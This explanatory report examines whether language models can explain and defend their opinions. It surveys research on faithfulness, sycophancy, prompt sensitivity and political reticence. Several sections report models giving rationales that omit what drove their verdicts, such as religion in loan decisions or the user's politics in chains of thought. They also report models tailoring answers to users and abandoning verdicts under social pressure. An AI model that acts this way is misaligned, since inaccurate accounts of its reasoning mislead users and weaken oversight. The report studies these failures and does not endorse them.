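# Can a Language Model Explain and Defend the Opinions It Gives?

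## What it means to explain and defend an opinion

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue text it is given. Chat models such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions. In this report, an opinion is a position that a model states on a question that evidence alone does not settle or on which informed people disagree, such as whether a country should admit more refugees. An opinion usually has two parts. The verdict is the position itself, such as "yes" or "option A". The rationale is the text that the model offers as its reasons, whether or not those reasons helped produce the verdict.

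Suppose someone asks a model whether voting should be compulsory, and it answers yes, because turnout would then represent the whole population. (This example is invented, as are all the numbers attached to it later.) The answer relies on three claims: that people who stay home on election day differ from people who vote, that a legal duty would bring them to the polls, and that a government ought to answer to an electorate that resembles the population. The first two are factual claims, and the third is a value judgment. Anyone deciding how much weight to give the answer will want to know whether the model can explain it and whether it can defend it. The answer's fluency is little help in judging either, because the same model will usually write an equally fluent case against compulsory voting if asked.

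### How a chat model comes to state an opinion

Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing documents. These include stories, interviews and forum arguments, so to predict them well, the model must reproduce the ways many different kinds of people talk and reason. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a system that can simulate a wide range of characters. In this account, later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, so a user who asks for an opinion is dealing with something like a character in a story that the model is writing. In a shorter version, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic expresses confidence that this is an important part of how current assistants behave, but leaves open how complete the account is and whether it will still fit as the later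 stages of training grow.

Only the modest part of this account is needed to explain how a model can give reasons for opinions. The training text contains many arguments for and against compulsory voting, so a model can produce a typical reason for either side before anyone has trained it towards a view.

The next stage uses human ratings. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to their choices. The usual formula, which Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, examines, gives each answer a hidden score *r* and sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

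$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a much higher score for A gives a chance close to one. The developer then trains the chat model to produce high-scoring answers. Raters see the text of a rationale but not the computation behind it, so they can reward it for being clear or agreeable but not for being true about the model. If they tend to favour answers that share their own views, the scores will reflect that preference.

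Some developers also train a model on a written description of the character they want it to have, and Anthropic publishes the one it uses for Claude. By default, Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do, and should give the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks for it. A persuasive essay written on request counts as a performance, not a sincere assertion, so under these rules a model that argues against compulsory voting on request has not contradicted itself. Anthropic's reason, given in a separate statement on political even-handedness, is that people do not want an AI model to push them towards a particular opinion. A model's answer about compulsory voting, including a refusal to take sides, may therefore partly reflect company policy.

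Many current models also write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, so written reasoning can influence a verdict only if it comes first. A rationale written after the verdict is a post-hoc explanation, though it may still be accurate, as when a driver correctly says afterwards why she braked. Even when the reasoning comes first, the verdict can also depend on things in the user's message that the reasoning never mentions, because the whole message is still part of the input. In its description of Claude, Anthropic asks that visible reasoning reflect the reasoning that really drives behaviour, but only tests can establish how far training achieves this aim.

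### Three questions that come apart

When a model defends an opinion, there are three separate questions to ask: whether the argument is good, whether it produced the verdict, and whether the model will stand by it. Evidence on one does little to answer the others, though a reader impressed by the answer on compulsory voting may feel that it settles all three.

A language model can give a reasonable argument for a decision that was partly caused by something the argument leaves out. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) reports an example from loan decisions. Its automated procedure uses a language model to propose features that might affect a decision. The procedure then writes two versions of each application, one that emphasizes the feature and one that removes it, and gives both to the model being tested. In one pair given to Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, the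 applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model approved one and rejected the other. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, calling it an insurmountable concern in the rejection and saying in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. It did not give religion as a reason in either case.

One flipped pair proves little, because a model can answer an identical prompt differently on two runs. The evidence lies in the count over many pairs. Let *n*₊ be the number of pairs in which the model approved only the version with the feature, and *n*₋ the number in which it approved only the other. Over *n* pairs the effect is

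$$\Delta = \frac{n_+ - n_-}{n}$$

Random flips should go both ways about equally often, so they tend to cancel. For religion, Δ was 0.037 over 2,500 applications, or about 92 extra approvals for applicants from minority religions. If religion made no difference, an imbalance that large would occur less than once in a million tries. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped cited religion as a factor.

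The effect is small, and for most applicants the sentence on religion changed nothing. But it did change a number of verdicts, and the rationales don't mention it. A high debt ratio is a good reason to refuse a loan, but it doesn't explain the refusal, since an application with the same ratio was approved. Loan decisions are not opinions, but the reframing was possible because several considerations bear on the case and no rule fixes their weights, which is at least as true of compulsory voting.

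Conversely, a rationale sometimes reports what moved the verdict but is worthless as an argument. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, come closest to testing actual opinions. They gave 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also revealed something about the user, such as a liberal or conservative leaning. Another model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to that leaning. In some cases it did. If a chain of thought notes that the user is conservative and records a decision to lean that way, and the answer then does, it is probably a fair account of what happened. But the user's politics are not evidence about whether to resettle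 refugees. Agreeing with a view only because the user holds it is sycophancy, even if the model is open about doing so.

The models often were not open about it. All 15 recorded the decision less often when the leaning appeared in a tool's output, such as a retrieved email, than when the same words appeared in the user's message. It is harder to say how often the leaning changed the answer. Gema and colleagues looked at answers that took a stance where the same model had stayed uncommitted without the hint. Between 43% and 58% of these answers matched the user's leaning, depending on how the hint was delivered. But each scenario appeared with both leanings, so a model that ignored the hint and always picked one of the two sides would match the leaning half the time.

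A model can also stand firm without a good argument. Anthropic's description of Claude lists a few things the model must never do, such as giving serious help to people who want to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse even when it cannot immediately counter an argument for doing one of these things, and to treat a persuasive argument as a reason for suspicion. There are sensible reasons for this rule, but a model that follows it will keep its verdict even when it is losing the argument. The rule covers actions, not opinions about voting, but it shows that a developer can try to train firmness directly. Firmness alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has a good answer to a challenge.

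Wu's experiments show the opposite failure. Fifteen models each chose the better answer in 200 pairs of AI-written answers and justified their choices. In one condition, the experimenter named the model's choice correctly and then applied explicit social pressure to change it. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. Most of the same models had objected when the experimenter calmly credited them with the choice they had not made, so an inability to look up the earlier choice does not explain this result. It shows that a model can abandon a verdict under disapproval that does nothing to weaken the argument for it. The figure should not be applied to political opinions in current models, because the models tested were mostly from 2024 and 2025 and were judging chatbot answers, where a preference may be slight to begin with.

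Whether an argument is sound is a separate question from why the model gave it. If the case for compulsory voting is sound, it is sound whether the model wrote it after weighing the alternatives, because the user seemed to like the idea, or because those words were common in its training text. A reader who only wants arguments to weigh can ignore where they came from. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, recommend roughly this attitude, with the model supplying considerations and the human deciding. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two positions are compatible because they suit different uses. Someone who checks the premises about turnout and then makes up her own mind relies on the argument itself, while someone who takes the verdict on trust, or expects the model to judge the next case by the same principle,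 relies on the argument having actually led the model to its verdict.

The second kind of reliance is hard to avoid with opinions. No single argument settles whether voting should be compulsory, for example. The verdict depends on how the model weighs representation against considerations such as the freedom to abstain, and the rationale usually presents only one side. If the user's apparent politics decided the verdict, the reader will misunderstand why the model reached it, even if every sentence in the rationale is true.

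### Plausible explanations, faithful explanations and tracking reasons

An explanation is plausible if it sounds reasonable to a reader, and faithful if it correctly reports what led the model to its verdict. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) credits this distinction, now standard in research on explaining AI systems, to a 2020 paper by Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation can have one quality without the other. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may reach a wrong answer and faithfully report how it got there, while a convincing explanation may omit what mattered.

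Language models easily produce plausible explanations, because developers train them to write coherent and helpful text and readers warm to explanations that match what they already believe. Researchers who measure plausibility mostly ask people to rate explanations or compare them with ones that people wrote. Neither method involves examining the model's decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite work in which people found explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. Readers can catch such an error on a factual question by checking the answer, but they can't check an opinion this way, so they will probably take longer to notice when its explanation is merely plausible.

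An explanation can be unfaithful because it leaves out something that affected the verdict, as in the loan decisions, or because it cites something that had no effect. The answer on compulsory voting would be unfaithful in the second way if the model would have said yes regardless of what it believed about turnout. Reasons that had no effect are easier to catch, because a tester can vary the reasons the explanation gives. To catch an omission, the tester has to find an influence that nobody mentioned, and there is no limit to the possible candidates.

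Moral dilemmas give some indication of how far a model's stated reasons can differ from its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded models' justifications on psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral reasoning, which runs from self-interest up to general principle. The models' justifications clustered in the top two stages, whereas adults mostly reason at stage four. Some models gave these high-stage justifications for choices that belonged to a lower stage. This mismatch does not show what drove the choices, but it suggests that the stated principles did not fully account for them, and that the stage of a justification is a poor guide to its accuracy.

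A model may fail to report what influenced its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that it lacks access to the internal processes that generate its output, since it writes an explanation by the same process as any other text. They add that asking for an explanation may alter the decision. The claim about access is stronger than the evidence for it, because a process that produces text could in principle also carry accurate information about itself. Faithfulness varies by model and by question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in factual multiple-choice questions given to 12 open-weight models. When a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations help an observer predict what they will answer next. A judge therefore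 has to test for faithfulness in the case at hand.

Unlike faithfulness, which concerns what a model reports, tracking reasons concerns how it behaves. A model tracks reasons if its verdict changes when the reasons for it change, and otherwise stays the same. Suppose the user in the running example adds that, in the country at issue, voters and non-voters have the same ages, incomes and political views. Compulsory voting would then add ballots without making the electorate more representative, so the stated reason for the verdict would no longer hold. The model should withdraw the verdict, hold it less firmly, or find other support for it. If the user instead adds that she has always disliked compulsory voting, the verdict should stay the same, because her dislike has no bearing on the question.

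A model could do well on both additions and still give a garbled account of why. It could also report accurately that it is flattering the user, while its opinions follow only the user's. Defending an opinion in the full sense means holding it against bad arguments and yielding to good ones, so a model that never changes its position fails, as does one that always gives way. Whether a model that passed could be said to have reasons, in the sense philosophers debate, is a separate question.

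### People and their reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published an experiment on how people explain their own choices. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. The pairs were identical, so no real difference in quality could explain people's choices. As Wu recounts, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and they talked about differences between the stockings instead. When asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

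Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about what the experiment proves. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that it tests the wrong thing, because the position of the stockings was a cause acting on the decision process, and introspection can reveal only the process itself. A shopper who came to feel that the last pair was the best may have reported that feeling accurately without knowing what caused it. The objection is persuasive as a defence of introspection, but it is less useful to someone relying on the shopper's advice, who would want to know that a different order might have changed it.

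Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggests where such explanations come from. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with a description of a baby's messy crib and some without it. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact they reported. Yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact, and students whose copy lacked it predicted much the same effect. The readers' explanations could have come from a theory of what moves readers that both groups shared. A language model has learned a great many common theories about why people hold their opinions, and it could construct a rationale from them without any information about its own workings.

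Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued more broadly that quick intuitions usually cause moral judgements, and that reasoning follows when somebody asks for a justification. The person then behaves like a lawyer building a case rather than a judge looking for the truth. Haidt's best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people say at once that it was wrong. They cite inbreeding, then remember the contraception, and cite emotional damage, then remember that the story rules it out. Many end by saying that they cannot explain why it is wrong but know that it is. They keep their verdict after giving up every reason they offered for it, which suggests that those reasons did not produce it.

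Haidt raises the same doubt about a political question. People who believe that life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion, and an earlier study treated the belief as the reason for their opposition. But the correlation is equally consistent with people opposing abortion first and then adopting the belief to support their position. Only an experiment that changed one and measured the effect on the other could show which explanation is right. The same kind of experiment would be needed to show whether a model that cites representation when it endorses compulsory voting does so for that reason.

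Haidt's claim describes how people judge, not how they ought to, and it allows for reasoned judgement as a rarer event. Much of the evidence came from outside the study of morality, and Haidt presented the claim as a plausible alternative, not an established fact. The most striking cases also involve taboos. Few people feel a flash of disgust about election law, and reasoning may well play a larger part in judgements about it. It is even less clear what in a language model would correspond to an intuition.

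People are therefore an unreliable standard for faithful explanation, and in other experiments they have defended choices that the experimenter had secretly swapped. A model whose rationale is partly unfaithful may be doing no worse than the person who asked for it. But the model is far easier to examine, because an experimenter can ask it the question about compulsory voting a thousand times, in separate conversations that carry nothing over, and change a single sentence between runs. Nisbett and Wilson could not have the same shopper choose again from the same stockings in a new order with no memory of the first choice.

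## Finding out whether the model has a settled opinion

The first reason to ask a model the same question a thousand times is to check that it has an opinion to examine. If a model supports compulsory voting under one wording and opposes it under another that means the same, it is too early to ask why it holds the view or how well it can defend it. This happens often enough to hinder research. In a debate experiment discussed later, the researchers discarded 155 of their 300 questions because the model's stance changed when they paraphrased the question.

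### Asking the same question sixty times

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on moral dilemmas, using a procedure that works just as well for opinions. Each dilemma had two possible actions, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages or refusing to. They worded each dilemma's question in three equivalent ways, listed the actions in both orders, and ran each of the six resulting prompts ten times, for sixty answers per dilemma. They sent every prompt in a new conversation.

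They also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, to 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most likely token. A model that leans 51 to 49 towards yes may then answer yes on every run, and repeating the question will not reveal how slight the lean is.

For the running example, the three forms might be "Should voting be compulsory?", "Should the law require citizens to vote?" and "Which is better, compulsory or voluntary voting?" A version that mentioned fines for not voting would not be a paraphrase, because it adds a consideration that could reasonably change the answer.

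Suppose the sixty answers contain 42 in favour, 12 against and 6 that take no side. The share of the commonest verdict is 42/60, or 70%. A second measure, entropy, takes in the whole spread of answers. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers of type *i*, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when every answer is the same and highest when all types of answer are equally common. With three types, the maximum is 1.58 bits. Here the entropy is 1.16 bits. A model with 42 answers in favour and 18 against would have the same 70% share but an entropy of only 0.88 bits, because it gives only two types of answer.

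Neither figure shows where the variation comes from, so the next step is to split the answers by prompt. Suppose the split by order looks like this:

| Option listed first | In favour | Against | No side | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory voting | 28 | 0 | 2 | 93% |
| Voluntary voting | 14 | 12 | 4 | 47% |
| Both orders together | 42 | 12 | 6 | 70% |

If order made no difference, a gap this wide would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The entropy is 0.35 bits in the first row and 1.43 in the second, or 0.89 on average. The drop from 1.16 to 0.89 measures how much knowing the order reduces uncertainty about the verdict. A model that gave 21 answers in favour, 6 against and 3 neutral in each order would have the same totals but no drop. That model would lean towards compulsory voting with some doubt, while the one in the table clearly favours it only when it comes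 first. The tester should make the same comparison between the three wordings, though with so few answers to each prompt, small differences will mostly be noise.

Sauter and Schirmer averaged over question forms and orders, so their results show how strongly a model leans, but not how much the wording changes its answers. For 19 of the 22 models, the median probability of choosing the rule-breaking action was below one half. Newer releases from most developers tended to be below one quarter, whereas an earlier study had found the models of its day close to one half. An average near zero does limit how much the wording can matter, because a model that breaks the rule in 3 of its 60 answers cannot be breaking it in most of its answers to any one prompt. But these dilemmas set a familiar rule, such as "do not kill", against some benefit. There is no such rule about election law, so newer models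 may well be less decisive about compulsory voting.

### When the layout decides

An order effect can make a model appear to have a whole set of values. In an earlier study, Takemoto asked several models about self-driving cars whose brakes fail. The model must choose who dies, for example three elderly people crossing on a red light or a man, a woman and a boy inside the car. Most of the models seemed to have consistent preferences, such as saving people over pets. Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated the experiment in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, using 50,000 scenarios and a small model, LLaMa2-7B-chat, and got nearly the same results.

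Then they changed only the presentation. Replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed the model's decisions, often to the opposite preference. Swapping the labels between the two outcomes also made a notable difference. Takemoto's scenarios were also unbalanced, with some features appearing more often under one label than the other. If the outcome that spares the young is usually Case 1, a model that tends to answer "Case 1" will appear to favor the young. With balanced scenarios, some models no longer showed a significant preference on several dimensions and seemed to be choosing at random.

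Oh and Demberg also tested scenarios without a dilemma, and the models stayed accurate however the prompt was laid out. The models could evidently handle the format, but their answers became unstable when values conflicted. Political opinions also involve conflicts of values, so the same instability could easily affect them. However, the study was finished by January 2025, and its models are several generations old.

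### Forced choices and free answers

Much of the early research on the politics of language models used questionnaires, often the Political Compass Test. The test uses responses to 62 statements to place the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) found that most studies using the test had forced models to pick one of its fixed answers. When models were not forced to choose, they gave substantively different answers. Their answers also depended on how the prompt forced the choice and how it phrased the statement, and changed again when the models could reply in their own words.

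Researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends it as a consistent and tractable basis for large comparisons, and cites Rozado's finding that models lean in the same direction across different questionnaires. This defence is reasonable if the goal is to measure a model's average lean. The test is less useful to someone relying on a single opinion, because the average over 62 statements can stay the same while individual answers change. Agreement between questionnaires also doesn't show that a model leans the same way when it writes free text.

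Most users get free-text answers. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes a one-week sample in which about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. So if a model has a leaning, users are more likely to encounter it in an explanation or a summary than in a bare verdict.

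*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats using 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries. For each post, a model answered five multiple-choice questions about whether it supported the position expressed. It also wrote a reply to the politician and a comment to go with a quotation of the post. A second model then classified the reply and the comment as supporting, opposing, neutral or uncertain. The temperature was zero throughout, so any differences owed little to chance.

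The detailed comparison covers 2,000 posts and one fairly small open-weight model, Gemma-3-12B. For 1,460 of the posts, at least four of the model's five multiple-choice answers agreed. Among those 1,460, the model's reply matched its multiple-choice verdict only 59.8% of the time, and all three methods agreed 48.9% of the time. The model therefore took the same stance in every format on 714 posts, just over a third of the original 2,000.

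Some of the mismatch comes from how the opinions were measured. People who checked the classifications found 31 of 35 correct for replies and 28 of 35 for comments. Osman and colleagues also read 30 of the disagreements, with one answer per method, 90 in all. Three answers had the wrong label, 22 expressed only weak or hedged agreement or disagreement, and ten missed the post's main point. So a good part of the inconsistency was between a firm choice and a weakly worded sentence rather than between support and opposition.

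They also tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a much more recent OpenAI model. Of 100 posts from Russia's ruling party, it consistently supported 4 and opposed 17. For the Russian opposition, it supported 42 and opposed 2. The model clearly leaned toward the opposition, but on more than half the posts from either side, it did not consistently support or oppose what the politician had written. Posts are short and often ambiguous, so a plainly worded question about compulsory voting would probably get steadier answers.

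### Models that decline to take sides

Six of the 60 invented answers took no side. A model that follows its developer's rules closely might take no side in 54 of 60 answers and endorse compulsory voting in the other six. The entropy of its answers would be only 0.47 bits, and its most common response would make up 90% of the total. The model would have a settled way of handling the question, but not a settled opinion about voting. It is therefore better to count refusals and balanced answers separately, and to give the share in favour both among all answers and among those that took a side.

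Anthropic says Claude "should generally avoid offering unsolicited political opinions", but operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can change this default. The word "unsolicited" seems to allow an answer when somebody asks, but some of Claude's training has been stricter. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. One is to answer so that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another, on subjects such as abortion and gun control, includes the sentence "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits.

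In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, OpenAI (2025) wanted them to answer moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal "without taking a stance", but to say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. One approved answer to a question about affirmative action begins "I don't have any opinions on that". But if a developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, the approved answer is a plain no. A tester therefore needs to know what hidden instructions a product contains.

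In another example from the same version, a user insists that the model pick a side, and the approved response is to flip an imaginary coin, which lands on yes. If a model really did choose at random when pressed, its forced choices would be no evidence of how it leans in other work.

The current version of the Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, is reorganized around five values, including honesty and human agency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Objectivity is still the default, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it thinks the person would like to hear it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in practice to the previous one and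 quotes an added example, headed "default political coverage should not be silently filtered". In the example, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision, and the approved answer gives the views of both supporters and critics.

Models don't always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against developers' published rules, using other models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation.

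A model that is reticent about politics may still have a leaning. Training for reticence rewards what the model writes when a political question comes up, and it may not change whatever tilts the model's other work. Osman and colleagues compared three open-weight models with their base versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. After that training, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from zero to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. In the disagreements they read closely, the model refused five times, always on a multiple-choice question and never in a reply or comment.

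One way to look for an unstated leaning is to compare how well a model helps each side of an issue. Anthropic's test of political bias uses 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same kind of help from opposing positions. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. A low score can reveal an unstated leaning, but a high score is weaker evidence that there is none, because a model could argue both sides equally well on request and still favour one when it had to choose. Most of the topics came from US politics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the grader, although GPT-5 gave broadly similar results in that role.

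### Stable habits and close questions

A model may give the same verdict every time only because it tends to agree with whatever a prompt proposes. DictaLM, one of the models that Osman and colleagues tested, never consistently opposed a post from any political group in the results they report, which suggests that it has this tendency. If every prompt proposed compulsory voting, such a model could say yes sixty times and appear to have a settled opinion. A question such as "Should citizens be free not to vote?" can expose the tendency, because a supporter of compulsory voting has to answer no. A model that says yes to this question too may have misread it, since Oh and Demberg cite work in which models handled negated statements badly.

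Even a model that answers the reversed question consistently may be repeating a position that its training rewarded. Asking the question repeatedly also doesn't test whether the model would keep its verdict after hearing a counterargument, which a later test covers.

An unsteady verdict, on the other hand, may reflect a close question. Someone who finds the case for compulsory voting only slightly stronger than the case against might answer yes one week and no the next without any fault in their judgment. The same can be true of a model that answers yes in 33 conversations out of 60, if the split is about the same under every wording and the model's answers describe the question as close when it can respond freely. A model that answers "clearly yes" 33 times and "clearly no" 27 times is overconfident in all 60 conversations.

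A model's verdict can also change because the situation has changed. Sauter and Schirmer added details to their dilemmas: an explicit statement of the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, a vivid description of someone's suffering, or a family tie to the people at risk. When verdicts shifted, models usually became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. In a small survey on 20 of the scenarios, the same kinds of detail shifted people's verdicts by 8 to 12 points, so shifts of this size don't make the models less settled than people. Whether a verdict should change depends on the detail. Many people would count a family tie as a reason to act differently, but a description of terrified screams mostly makes what the reader already knew more vivid.

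## Reading the reasons a model gives

Once a model has given the same verdict often enough to count as having an opinion, a judge can read its reasons. This requires no experiment, and sometimes reveals a fault serious enough to make one unnecessary. But the judge first has to choose whether to read the reasoning the model writes before its verdict or the explanation it gives when asked afterwards.

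### Reasons before the verdict and reasons after it

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasons a model gives when it reasons step by step before deciding with those it gives when it decides first and explains afterwards. It used 640 versions of the self-driving-car dilemma, in which the model had to choose which of two groups to save. The groups varied in age, gender, fitness, social status and size. A second model sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight concerned consequences, such as saving the most lives or the person with the most to contribute, and eight concerned duties, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable.

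The researchers then subtracted the share of duty-based reasons from the share of consequence-based ones. Averaged over all the models, the difference was 0.05 when the reasons came before the decision and 0.23 when they came after it. If every reason belongs to one group or the other, consequence-based reasons made up 52.6% of the total before the decision and 61.5% after it. Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning written before the decision as favouring duty, but on average it did so only in the dilemmas about gender and social status.

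The order also changed what the models chose, so this doesn't show that they think about duty and then talk about consequences. When the groups differed in size, models saved the larger one about 79% of the time if they reasoned first and 64% if they decided first. The two sets of reasons therefore partly explain different decisions, and some of the shift may be accurate reporting of those decisions. For example, a model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals can't justify its choice by the number of lives saved, and the obvious alternative, helping the doctor's future patients, is also a consequence.

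Samway and colleagues found some evidence that the reasons a model writes before deciding are a better guide to its decision than those it writes afterwards. How often a model gave a particular reason before deciding was linked to how often it saved the larger group, and this link was weaker for reasons given afterwards. But because this evidence comes from comparing models, it can't show that a given reason produced a given decision.

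The mix of reasons may also be different in current models. In five of six comparisons, a model trained to reason at length leaned more towards consequences in its reasoning than a similar ordinary model told to think step by step.

The order of explanation and verdict matters for everyday conflicts too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. On 100 unaltered posts, asking the models to explain before judging, instead of after, changed 22.8% of the verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed least, at 13%, and Qwen 2.5 most, at 30%. There were five possible verdicts, so some of these changes were small, such as from "the other person is at fault" to "no one is". With no change to the prompt, the models gave inconsistent verdicts across three runs on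 8.3% of posts.

Newer models seem steadier. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared answers to moral scenarios with reasoning switched on and off, taking the majority verdict from three runs each way. The verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. In all five families, the stated ethical theory changed more often than the verdict, including in 11% of scenarios for GPT-5.5. With only three runs each way, some of these changes may be due to chance. Still, a model may give the same verdict in both modes but explain it differently, so a judge should use one order throughout, preferably the one users will see.

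### Asking the question both ways round

A rationale can look sound because the reader sees only one of the standards the model applies. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with 4,834 pairs of factual questions, such as whether one film came out later than another. Each pair made the same comparison in both directions, so the correct answer was yes to one question and no to the other. The models answered each question separately, ten times, reasoning step by step before each answer.

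In one pair of questions, the researchers first asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs. In the example they print, it argued that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern hemisphere. They then asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river. The correct answer is yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

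The point about continents is fussy, but someone who saw only that answer might accept it. It looks like an excuse only when read beside the other answer, in which the model compared the same two places without difficulty. Whatever led the model to apply a different standard appears in neither rationale. Researchers found the shifting standard in the loan decisions the same way, by putting two rationales side by side.

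Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions. Its answers to the whole group of similar questions had to lean towards yes or towards no. And the question it did worse on had to be the one where following that lean would give the wrong answer. The rates were as follows:

| Model | Share of pairs that met all three conditions |
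|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (not trained as an assistant) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long reasoning | 0.25% |
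| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short reasoning | 0.04% |

OpenAI's reasoning models are missing because the company does not publish their reasoning text. Ambiguous pairs could account for some of the lowest rates, though hardly for GPT-4o-mini's. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed a filter for unclear wording and still judged 2% of them ambiguous, which is more than the rate for nine of the sixteen entries. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with short reasoning partly because it often declined to answer. At least one of its ten responses gave no usable verdict on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with long reasoning.

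The wording may also affect which facts a model recalls, and the model may then reason honestly from them. In a median of 52% of the flagged pairs across eight models, only the facts were inconsistent, as when a model gave the same film two release dates. But in a median of 18%, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which faulty recall can't explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B before it began to reason. The best of many simple statistical models they tried could use that activity to predict about two thirds of the variation in how often Llama answered yes to different types of question. At least part of the lean was therefore present before the reasoning started.

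These were factual questions, and Arcuschin and colleagues warn that subjective ones are harder because several arguments may be valid at once. It is also easy to write a pair of opinion questions that aren't opposites. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) told six models what the user believed about abortion, then asked whether abortion was "totally justified" or, in a separate prompt, "totally unjustified". A model could consistently say no to both, since abortion might be justified only in some circumstances, but the scoring treated a no to one as support for the other. "Is compulsory voting better than voluntary voting?" and its reverse make a better pair, provided the model may also answer that neither is better.

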